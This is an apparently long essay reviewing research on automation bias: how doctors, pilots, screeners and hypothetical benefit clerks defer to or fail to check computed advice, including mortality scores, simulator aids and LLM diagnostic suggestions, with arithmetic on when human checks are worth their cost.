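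Friedman and Kahn were worried about a use that some people intended. A former employee of APACHE Medical Systems recalls, in InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, that in the 1990s the company gave both care providers and those who financed care predictions of mortality, length of stay and the resources needed to sustain life. In 1993 the NIH funded a George Washington University study of a version of APACHE that gave clinicians risk estimates in real time. The researchers planned to examine how its numbers and colour codes influenced doctors' knowledge, attitudes and communication.

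### How hospitals used it

APACHE's established role, however, is in research and in comparing intensive-care units. Soares and Dongelmans write that doctors should not use such scores to guide decisions about individual patients, but that the scores are useful for describing the patients in a study and for benchmarking, which means comparing units after allowing for how ill their patients were. (As their title suggests, they object to using the 1985 version even for that.)

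Benchmarking uses the same probabilities in a different way. Adding up the predicted probabilities for all the patients in a unit gives the number of deaths to expect, and dividing the actual number by this gives the standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = observed deaths / (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ).

If a unit treats 500 patients whose predicted probabilities of death add up to 100, and 80 of them die, its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.8. A unit that admits sicker patients has more expected deaths, so admitting them doesn't in itself raise its ratio. The ratio may influence how a hospital organises its care, but it doesn't determine which patients stay on a ventilator.

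The scores work better for groups than for individual patients because many errors cancel out over a large group. In *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients* (2005), Booth, Short and colleagues, most of them employees of the drug company Eli Lilly, note that it may be impossible to get errors in calculating APACHE II scores below 15%. They found that applying the score to individuals often put patients in the wrong category. Suppose each extra point multiplies the odds of death by 1.15. A score that is three points too high then makes a 50% risk of death look like 60%, and a unit that stopped treatment at 55% would stop treating that patient because of the error.

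Doctors also seem to have rarely consulted the scores. According to Relias Media's *Hippocrates in the ICU*, most clinicians use no formal risk assessment for their prognoses, and few calculate an APACHE score before discussing the end of life with a family. This is a trade publication's impression rather than a count. In a pilot survey by the University of Miami, most of the forty people surveyed had never used a prognostic scoring system, but the survey is poor evidence about intensive care because the respondents came from many specialties and some worked in information technology. If the impression is right, Friedman and Kahn's process stopped at an early stage, because doctors can't get into the habit of following a score they rarely look up.

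This may be partly because the first APACHE was too complex and time-consuming for routine use. A prediction based on the first 24 hours also becomes less useful as the doctor sees how the patient responds to treatment. And the predictions may usually have matched what doctors already believed, in which case even a more accurate model would change few decisions. Relias Media's *Objectives on life-support withdrawal are unreliable* cites researchers who found that APACHE III and clinical judgement gave much the same results when used to calculate the money saved by withdrawing life support.

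Comparing units remains a major use of the scores. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems*, a 2025 guide for intensive-care doctors, explains how a hospital can use them to compare its units' performance with that of others and choose what to improve. However, *Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States* describes APACHE II as still widely used and says that assessing severity helps doctors estimate prognoses and decide whom to treat first, so scores may still have some informal influence on the care of individual patients.

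### The SUPPORT trial

The best evidence on whether computed prognoses change what doctors do comes from a large American trial. SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, used its own prognostic model instead of APACHE's hospital mortality estimate. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) describe developing the model in a first, observational phase with 4,301 seriously ill patients at five centres. The model estimated survival over 180 days, and they compared its predictions with doctors' independent estimates.

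In the second phase, the researchers tested an intervention in a block-randomised trial. *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* reports 2,652 patients in the intervention arm and 2,152 in the control arm, all with one of nine serious illnesses and in one of five teaching hospitals. The intervention supplied prognostic information, including the risk of severe disability after two months, and a record of what patients and families wanted. It also included a nurse who arranged meetings and helped people talk to each other.

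Care did not change. GeriPal's *legacy of support 15 years later* lists the main outcomes, none of which the intervention affected:

- how early doctors wrote orders not to resuscitate;
- whether doctors knew their patients' wishes about resuscitation;
- how many days patients spent in intensive care before they died;
- how many patients reported moderate or severe pain;
- how much of the hospital's resources they used.

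Connors et al. (1995) reported an adjusted resource-use ratio of 1.05 for the intervention arm relative to the control arm, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.12. The intervention patients may have used slightly more, and the interval excludes a saving of more than about 1%. If doctors had started to stop treatment whenever the computed prognosis was poor, resource use should have fallen noticeably. The average could hide some deference if doctors also treated patients with good prognoses more intensively. But days in intensive care before death, which were measured only in patients who died, didn't change either.

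The investigators had the opposite worry to Friedman and Kahn's. In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, they concluded that more opportunity for doctors and patients to communicate might not be enough to change established practices, and that "more proactive and forceful measures may be needed".

It is less clear why the intervention failed. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists eleven possible explanations, including that staff did not carry out the intervention as designed, that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, and that it presented the information badly. If doctors barely took in the prognoses, the trial is weak evidence of how they treat numbers they do take in. Another explanation is that the intervention needed more years on site. This matters for Friedman and Kahn's argument, which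 begins with trust that builds gradually, because a trial may end before that has happened. APACHE's longer history partly fills this gap, but that evidence is much less rigorous.

The doctors in SUPPORT could also disregard the computer much more easily than the benefit clerk can. They could examine the patient and read the test results themselves. They received a probability rather than a proposed decision, so they had nothing to approve or refuse. A doctor who ignored a prognosis carried on with the treatment, whereas a clerk who ignores the program's proposal has to decide the case herself while the queue grows. SUPPORT is therefore good evidence that making computed advice available is not enough to make people defer to it, but weak evidence about systems whose output takes effect once a person approves it. Trials in which physicians receive wrong advice test deference more directly.

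Intensive care also has software that gives instructions. *Rational use of computerized protocols in the intensive care unit* (Morris, 2001) describes protocols that generate specific therapy instructions for each patient, which different clinicians can carry out with almost no variation. Morris recommends them because intensive care produces more information than people can take into account, and because explicit decision-support tools have improved results for patients. Clinicians are supposed to follow these instructions, and the system's purpose is to make treatment uniform. Friedman and Kahn's prediction fits these protocols better than it fits APACHE, since a clinician can act on an instruction without first deciding what it implies. But she can often see how the patient responds and change the treatment if it isn't working, a safeguard that a forecast of death doesn't offer.

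## Flight simulators: following a wrong recommendation

During the SUPPORT trial, nobody knew which prognoses were wrong. In a flight simulator, researchers can make the computer give a wrong instruction on purpose, leave the correct readings on the screen, and count how many people follow the instruction. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail, along with several follow-ups.

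### An hour with a fallible aid

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to press one button whenever a gauge entered its red zone and another whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who looked away for too long missed the event.

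Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid might miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. All of them still remembered at the end that the gauges and the map were accurate, so they had good reason to trust a gauge over the aid when the two disagreed.

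Each student faced 100 events, and the aid was right about 88 of them. It gave no alert for six, so students could make omission errors. For the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error.

The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Both groups had the same instruments and the same tasks, so the difference is hard to blame on general inattention. (Skitka also gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six make it 59%. The trade journal Aviation Today, reporting on the 1999 article, has the 41% and 3%.)

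Commission errors were even more common. On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Skitka's percentages are consistent with 39 participants, of whom 38 made at least one such error and nine followed all six wrong instructions, although Cummings later wrote that 39 of 40 participants made such errors.

On average, the students guessed that the aid noticed about 81% of events, when it noticed 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. So a belief that the aid was nearly perfect doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Commission errors were more closely associated with feeling that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66). However, the students answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour after the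 fact.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. The gain came from the 88 events about which the aid was right, where the aided students scored 83.03 and the others 71.85. That is an advantage of about 0.13 correct responses per event. On the other twelve events, subtraction shows that the aided students scored about 5.6 and the others about 11.8, a disadvantage of about 0.52 per event. If the aid fails on a share *x* of events and people's behaviour stays the same, it helps on balance as long as

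0.13(1 − *x*) > 0.52*x*,

which means as long as *x* is below about 20%. In the experiment *x* was 12%.

This calculation treats all events as equally important, which would be a bad assumption in an aircraft where one wrong instruction shuts down a working engine and the others only save the pilot a glance at a gauge. By this measure, having a person check the aid barely changed the results on this task. The students scored 88.67, and someone who always obeyed the aid and did nothing else would have scored 88. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but they also got about five events wrong that the aid had got right.

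### Pilots and the false fire warning

Students flying for course credit have little experience and nothing at stake, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a study in 1998 with professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Aviation Today describes the most striking event, in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire.

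Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine when the warning appeared. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that they expected with the event but that had not appeared. This is a problem for any organisation that audits its reviewers by asking whether they checked. A benefit clerk who approved a proposal because of the applicant's high income might sincerely recall a payslip that confirmed it, even if she never opened the file.

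Aviation Today mentions another study, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with traditional paper checklists. The gap suggests that the equipment, and not just pilots' caution about engines, strongly affected their decisions.

### Warnings, colleagues and training

Two obvious responses are to tell people to check and to have a second person check as well. Skitka's second experiment tested both with 144 students and much the same simulator. Some students flew alone and others flew in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

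The researchers gave one group of students the usual instructions, which said they could verify the aid's recommendations. They told a second group that they must verify them. They told a third group the same, but also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

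| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| "Verify" on the screen | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Instruction that they must verify | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Training about the two kinds of error | No significant effect | Average of 2.59 out of 6, against 3.84 with the usual instructions |

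The most surprising of these results is that pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each had a 31% chance of missing an event, and their lapses were independent, both would miss it only about 10% of the time, and a pair would miss about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. The second crew member therefore can't have been an independent check of this kind.

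One reason may be social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do. An office that required two signatures from busy clerks might get a similar result, especially if each clerk assumed the other had read the file. The office could do better if the second clerk decided the case without seeing the program's proposal or the first clerk's signature, but the experiment did not test that.

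Training about the errors themselves did reduce commission errors by about a third, but it did not reduce omission errors. This is plausibly because a wrong instruction gives people a definite moment to check. To avoid an omission error, they have to keep watching the gauges, with one hand on the joystick, even when nothing on the screen prompts them to. The training might persuade a clerk to look at the payslip before she approves a refusal, but she would still have no particular reason to suspect a forged tenancy agreement that the program had not flagged.

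Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a comparison of crews and individuals published in 2000. But according to an account of two concurrent studies from the same line of research, one with students and one with professional pilots, training about automation bias reduced the students' omission errors. It is reasonably clear that such training can help, but much less clear which errors it reduces. Even the trained students in Skitka's experiment followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

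The evidence on accountability is also mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some of their professional pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. That may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. In a separate experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Sterz and colleagues' suggestion that accountability sharpens attention therefore has some experimental support, but only from the students.

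Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The last claim fits Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate", but it is too strong if it means that training is useless. A reduction of a third could make a short briefing worthwhile, but it would not be enough to justify relying on human approval for decisions where one wrong approval is disastrous.

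### Do people look and disagree, or not look?

People might follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the gauges, or because they look but trust the computer more. These two causes need different remedies, and the simulator results alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

Skitka's scenario studies made sure that people knew what the gauges showed. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft and heard a bang. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students faced this choice 18 times, with different figures for how accurate the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

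Participants as a group showed no preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, the vast majority followed it, and when both were equally reliable, the choices split about evenly. Some individuals consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, but these tendencies cancelled out. Skitka concludes that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to check other sources before they act, rather than because they check them and discount what they find.

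If this is right, it is fairly encouraging, because an office could reduce commission errors by showing the payslip next to the proposal instead of leaving the clerk to look for it. But the students were reading about an aircraft and weren't flying it, so they had time to think, and they had no boss to please. They also knew exactly how reliable each source was, which a clerk almost never does. People can also fail to take in information that is in front of them. Bainbridge noted that operators wrote down numbers without noticing what they were. The study shows that people can weigh a computer's advice sensibly when someone lays out the conflict for them, but not that they will do so in a busy office where nobody has pointed the conflict out.

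### Doctors and wrong advice from AI

The simulator's aid produced only short instructions about gauges. Today's AI systems can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and many of their users have years of professional training. Several recent experiments have tested whether doctors follow wrong advice under these conditions.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* picks out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as the clearest example. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped much better with wrong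 suggestions, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A language model had a smaller effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

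Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% when the recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when some contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six recommendations in the second group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points if the errors did not affect the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

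Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the difference is the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also measured how well clinicians decided on treatment for acute respiratory failure without AI. They chose correctly 62% of the time on their own, and inaccurate AI predictions made them significantly less accurate. They treated more patients who did not need it and left untreated more patients who did.

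Even so, a doctor who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake independently, because the same cases often mislead both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) in which it was wrong and they could see its suggestion. In other consultations, the AI ran in the background and physicians could not see its suggestion, yet they still gave its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of deference than the 57%, but it was not statistically significant.

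Reviewers may approve wrong outputs because they aren't looking or because the cases are hard. To tell which, an organisation that measures rubber-stamping by counting these approvals needs a comparison group that decides the same cases without seeing the system's output. Skitka's study had such a group for omission errors. It missed only 3% of the events, compared with 41% in the aided group, so task difficulty explains very little of the aided group's misses.

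Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were much harder to mislead. They performed better with AI overall and tended to keep their own initial assessments when the AI disagreed, whether or not it was right. They gave up a correct assessment for a wrong suggestion at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not increase that rate, contrary to the researchers' expectations and the argument about overloaded reviewers. But there were few such cases to analyse, and the researchers found signs that pathologists' errors followed the AI more closely when time was short.

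The pathologists may have been stubborn because they had already formed a view when they saw the AI's. Having reviewers assess a case before they see the AI's view is one of the easier changes an organisation could make. But people who stick to their first assessment also reject good advice, and the change only works if reviewers have time to make a first assessment, which a clerk with 420 files a day does not.

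Two other trials changed the advice itself. The study of respiratory failure tested a system that withheld its inaccurate predictions. This undid part of the damage, but clinicians then became more likely not to treat patients who needed it. Perhaps some of them took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the students did when the aid failed to flag an event.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light that the researchers computed from the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher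 than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This gain is useful, and unlike a general warning, the traffic light marks which recommendations to doubt. But it is unclear how much more the physicians were checking. They may have scored higher simply by believing the three other models instead of ChatGPT. If so, the arrangement is safer only when the models don't share the same error, and a physician who learned to trust the green light would have even less reason to read the case herself.

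### Hours and years

Early writers expected people to stop checking gradually, as a system built up a good record. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. Skitka's students flew for 67 minutes in total, and the physicians in Pakistan worked for 75. Skitka's results are also totals for the whole session, so they don't show whether the students became more careless from the first flight to the last.

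The simulator results show that deference doesn't take years to develop. Students who had just heard that the aid was fallible followed most of its wrong instructions within about an hour. If reviewers begin at that level, an office could have a rubber-stamping problem in its first week, and a manager who waits for signs of gradual decline may never see any.

Reviewers could get worse or better at catching errors over time. Real systems are usually wrong much less often than the aids and chatbots in these trials, which erred in 12% to 50% of cases, and people tend to check reliable systems less. But reviewers may also learn from experience how a system fails. In the respiratory study, withholding predictions led to more undertreatment among clinicians who were new to AI but not among those who had used it before. However, the experienced clinicians may have differed in other ways, and Parasuraman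 and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. A direct test would require following the same reviewers for years and planting errors in their work throughout.

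## Monitoring experiments: why reliable systems are checked less

An experiment older than Skitka's shows how soon people's monitoring can start to get worse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants had to do a tracking task by hand, manage the fuel, and supervise an automated routine that checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, all at the same time. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

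The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level. For others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency and presented their results as the first empirical evidence that it harms performance.

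The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability. It doesn't show that people check good systems less than bad ones, because a routine that missed many malfunctions at a constant rate also counted as steady. A plausible explanation is that people with a steady routine soon learned how often it failed and had no reason to revise their estimate, whereas people with a changing routine couldn't rely on ten minutes of good performance to predict the next ten. A benefit program that performs the same way every day is closer to the steady routine.

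When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference, so they were evidently able to see the failures. With three tasks, however, checking the automated display meant looking away from the tracking task, where a lapse would show immediately. Neglecting the automated task usually had no consequences, because the automated routine usually worked.

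Giving reviewers no other duties would probably help a clerk who also answers the telephone. But a clerk who only approves proposals, at 420 files a day, still has the next file competing for her attention. The participants did well when monitoring was their only task, but their sessions lasted only 30 minutes, roughly the limit that Bainbridge gave for effective watching, so their results are little evidence of how well someone would monitor all day.

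### Very reliable systems

In a later experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots for either 30 or 60 minutes, then had them watch for automation failures in a flight simulation at one of three reliability settings. Constant high reliability made people more complacent. People catch more failures when automation is less reliable, but still fewer than when they monitor by hand.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies that also looked at trust, experience and task complexity. The more people trusted the system, the less effectively they monitored it. In an earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) suggests that with highly reliable systems, complex tasks and extensive experience may severely impair people's ability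 to notice unanticipated states. This is the most important part of the early writers' prediction, since an adviser with a long record and complicated output has both features. But the conclusion is cautious and comes from a simulator, where "extensive" experience is much shorter than a career.

Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and his colleagues later found that experiencing a failure affected people's reliance on an aid more strongly than experiencing reliable operation did. A clerk who has once approved a disastrous refusal may therefore check carefully for quite a while, but only if she finds out about the failure. If she has stopped opening files and the applicants she wrongly turned down don't appeal, the program will seem to her to have a perfect record.

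### Fewer errors, and less for the reviewer to do

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean worse results, because a more reliable system makes fewer errors to begin with. As an invented example, suppose an early version of a program and a much better later version each produce 1,000 proposals.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 5 |
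| Reviewer's detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 1.5 |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 3.5 |

The public is better off with the later version, since 3.5 errors pass instead of 10. But the reviewer now catches only 1.5 errors, down from 40. Without her, the number of errors that pass would rise from 10 to 50 with the early version, but only from 3.5 to 5 with the later one. So an office can truthfully report that its results have improved under human oversight, even though almost all of the improvement came from the program.

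Keeping her detection rate at 80% would not have changed this much, since she would catch four errors per thousand files instead of 1.5. At ten minutes per file, checking a thousand files properly takes about 167 hours. She would spend about four hours for each error she caught with the early version, and about 42 hours, a full week's work, with the later one. Few managers would probably pay for that, and it is hard to blame a clerk for checking less carefully when she senses that her effort achieves very little.

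### When a check is worth its cost

A check has value only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss that a wrong output causes if nobody stops it, and *c* the cost of a check. The check prevents a loss of *L* with probability *pd*, so it pays on average only if

*pdL* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong benefit decision does £500 of harm (*L*), a ten-minute check costs £5 (*c*), and the clerk catches 80% of the errors in files she opens (*d*). Each check prevents £20 of harm on average when 5% of decisions are wrong, but only £2, less than the check costs, when 0.5% are wrong. Checking breaks even at an error rate of *p* = *c*/(*dL*), which here is 1.25%.

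The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers sometimes introduce by rejecting correct outputs. If the clerk wrongly overrides 1% of the correct proposals she checks, she will spoil about ten out of a thousand. With the early version, she catches 40 errors, so her checks still prevent many more wrong decisions than they cause. With the later version, there are only five errors to find, so her checks would cause more wrong decisions than they prevented, even if she caught all five.

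By this reasoning, a reviewer who checks less as a system improves may be doing what she should. Calling her complacent implies that she is at fault, which we can't show without knowing how often she should have checked. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures if she rarely checks a routine that rarely fails. In the 1993 experiment, people with a changing routine did better, which shows that the others could have caught more failures, but not that doing so would have been worth the attention it took from their other tasks.

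However, the calculation depends on whose loss counts. The applicant bears most of the £500 loss. If a wrong approval costs the clerk only the equivalent of £20, and she values the effort of a check at £5, she gains from checking only if more than 31% of proposals are wrong. Rewards for finding errors might not help much when errors are rare, because she would seldom earn one.

Very large losses reverse the conclusion. If a wrong output could do £1 million of damage, a £5 check would be worthwhile even if only one output in 100,000 were wrong, since it would prevent £8 of damage on average. The break-even error rate would be about one in 160,000. To be 95% confident from her own experience that the true rate is lower, a reviewer would need about 480,000 outputs in a row without an error, by the same rule of three that applied to predictions of death. At 42 files a day that would take her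 about fifty years, and she will feel that the system is safe long before then.

Correlated errors also make checks more valuable. If a program misreads one format of payslip, it will misread every payslip in that format, and a clerk who notices the first case can have the fault repaired. If each error she catches leads to a repair that prevents 20 more, a check at the 0.5% error rate would prevent £42 of harm instead of £2. This is a reason to check some outputs carefully, though a small sample is usually enough to expose a detectable recurring fault.

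Errors can also cluster in time. A program with an average error rate of 0.5% might make almost no errors for months and then get a tenth of its proposals wrong in the week after a software update. Checking would catch many errors that week, but the clerk's habits would have formed in the months before it. An office could tell reviewers when the software has changed and ask for full checks for a while, which would take little extra work. This wouldn't help with a change that nobody at the office knew about, such as a landlord's new style of tenancy agreement.

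For an oracle's advice on matters of great consequence, *L* is enormous, so checking is worthwhile even when errors are far too rare for anyone to notice. Experience with ordinary software, where checking less is often sensible, would prepare people badly for overseeing such advice.

### Looking and still missing

To prevent complacency, an employer could record whether a clerk opens every file, but the clerk might still miss errors. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, people searched pictures for a target, much as airport staff search X-ray images of luggage. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed roughly quadrupled. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

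The effect of rarity on detection can be very large. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They seem to have adjusted what they looked for to how often they had seen it, rather than simply neglecting the search, since they were looking for all the items at once.

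Signal detection theory provides part of the explanation by separating two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person can tell a target from its background. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that studies disagree about whether the rarity of targets reduces sensitivity, but consistently find that it makes people require more evidence.

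Such a shift can be rational, for much the same reason that checking less can be. If *p* is the proportion of images that contain a target, a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, whether misses or false alarms, should report a target only when what she sees is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely with a target as without one. That ratio is 1 if half the images contain a target and 99 if 1% do. In the simplest version of the theory, someone with a *d′* of 2 would catch 84% of targets in the first situation and only about 10% in the second, even though her ability to tell targets from non-targets is the same. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should demand no more evidence at 1% than she did at 50%. Missing a bomb or a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, so the shift is dangerous in those searches.

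Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of an urban hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session, although the images were the same. The evidence is unusually good because the misses occurred in a real clinic and the comparison rules out the possibility that the cases were too hard.

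Several obvious remedies work poorly. Some misses happen because people get into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" too quickly, and in easy searches, letting them correct their last answer removes these misses. Chen and Howe report from earlier work that in difficult searches, neither asking people to confirm their answer nor making them search longer solves the problem. Adding a second searcher doesn't bring the miss rate below that of the better searcher alone, which fits Skitka's finding that a second crew member made no significant difference. An "Are you sure?" box on the clerk's screen would probably catch little besides slips of the finger.

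*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, found that they too missed rare fakes, and its data don't support feedback as a remedy. It also describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people began to call purplish dots blue when blue dots became rare. This suggests that people sometimes lower their standard for reporting something when it becomes rare. A clerk who rarely sees a real error might start sending proposals back over trivial problems. Her override rate would then look healthy while serious errors went through.

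All of this evidence comes from tasks that involve looking at pictures. A clerk comparing a payslip with a proposal has a definite figure to find, so the effect may not be the same size. The reasoning about the criterion still applies, because the clerk also has to decide how odd a file must look before acting on it.

### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation could add artificial ones. Airports do this with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. She sees more threats and gets feedback that real bags almost never provide, and the airport gets a record of her detection rate. At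 many European airports, a screener whose rate is too low has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Some evidence suggests that frequent targets help people find rare ones. Chen and Howe describe a laboratory experiment in which people searched 1,000 luggage images, only 2% of which contained a threat. At intervals the researchers inserted a block of 40 images, half of them with a threat, and told people whether they had answered correctly. People then missed rare threats no more often than frequent ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes these blocks as the only remedy in that research that improved detection of rare targets, though Chen and Howe give a more favorable account of another remedy, adding decoys of the same kind as the target.

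The method also worked with professional airport staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013). Threats were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last, according to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last.

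Planting errors also leads people to raise more false alarms. In the laboratory experiment with bursts, sensitivity stayed about the same, so people had become more willing to report a threat but no better at recognising one. Studies of airport screeners and of laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer did find better sensitivity as well. When sensitivity doesn't improve, whether planting errors is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At an airport, a false alarm only means opening a bag. In a benefit office, it could mean refusing money to someone entitled to it, unless the clerk's doubt only leads to a second look.

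The benefit of a burst also fades within a few dozen images, so Chen and Howe tried planting targets continuously. In their comparison arrangement, two people searched each image, as in Australian breast screening, and a third settled disagreements. In the new arrangement, only one person searched each real image, and participants used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

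In the first experiment, people searched for a faint letter T and took an average of 22.8 seconds, instead of 13.5, to decide that an image contained no target. They probably both found more targets and raised more false alarms. The second experiment used blurry discs that looked more like tumours, and again hits and false alarms both rose while sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one. The experiments were small and tested young adults instead of radiologists. They also set a demanding standard, because planted targets had to beat a second reader, not just a lone reader without planted targets.

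Planted errors seem to help people find only errors of the same kind. In the experiments with decoys, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. A clerk who regularly sees planted misread payslips will probably get better at noticing that kind of error, but there is no good reason to expect her to notice that the program treats tenants in one district unfairly.

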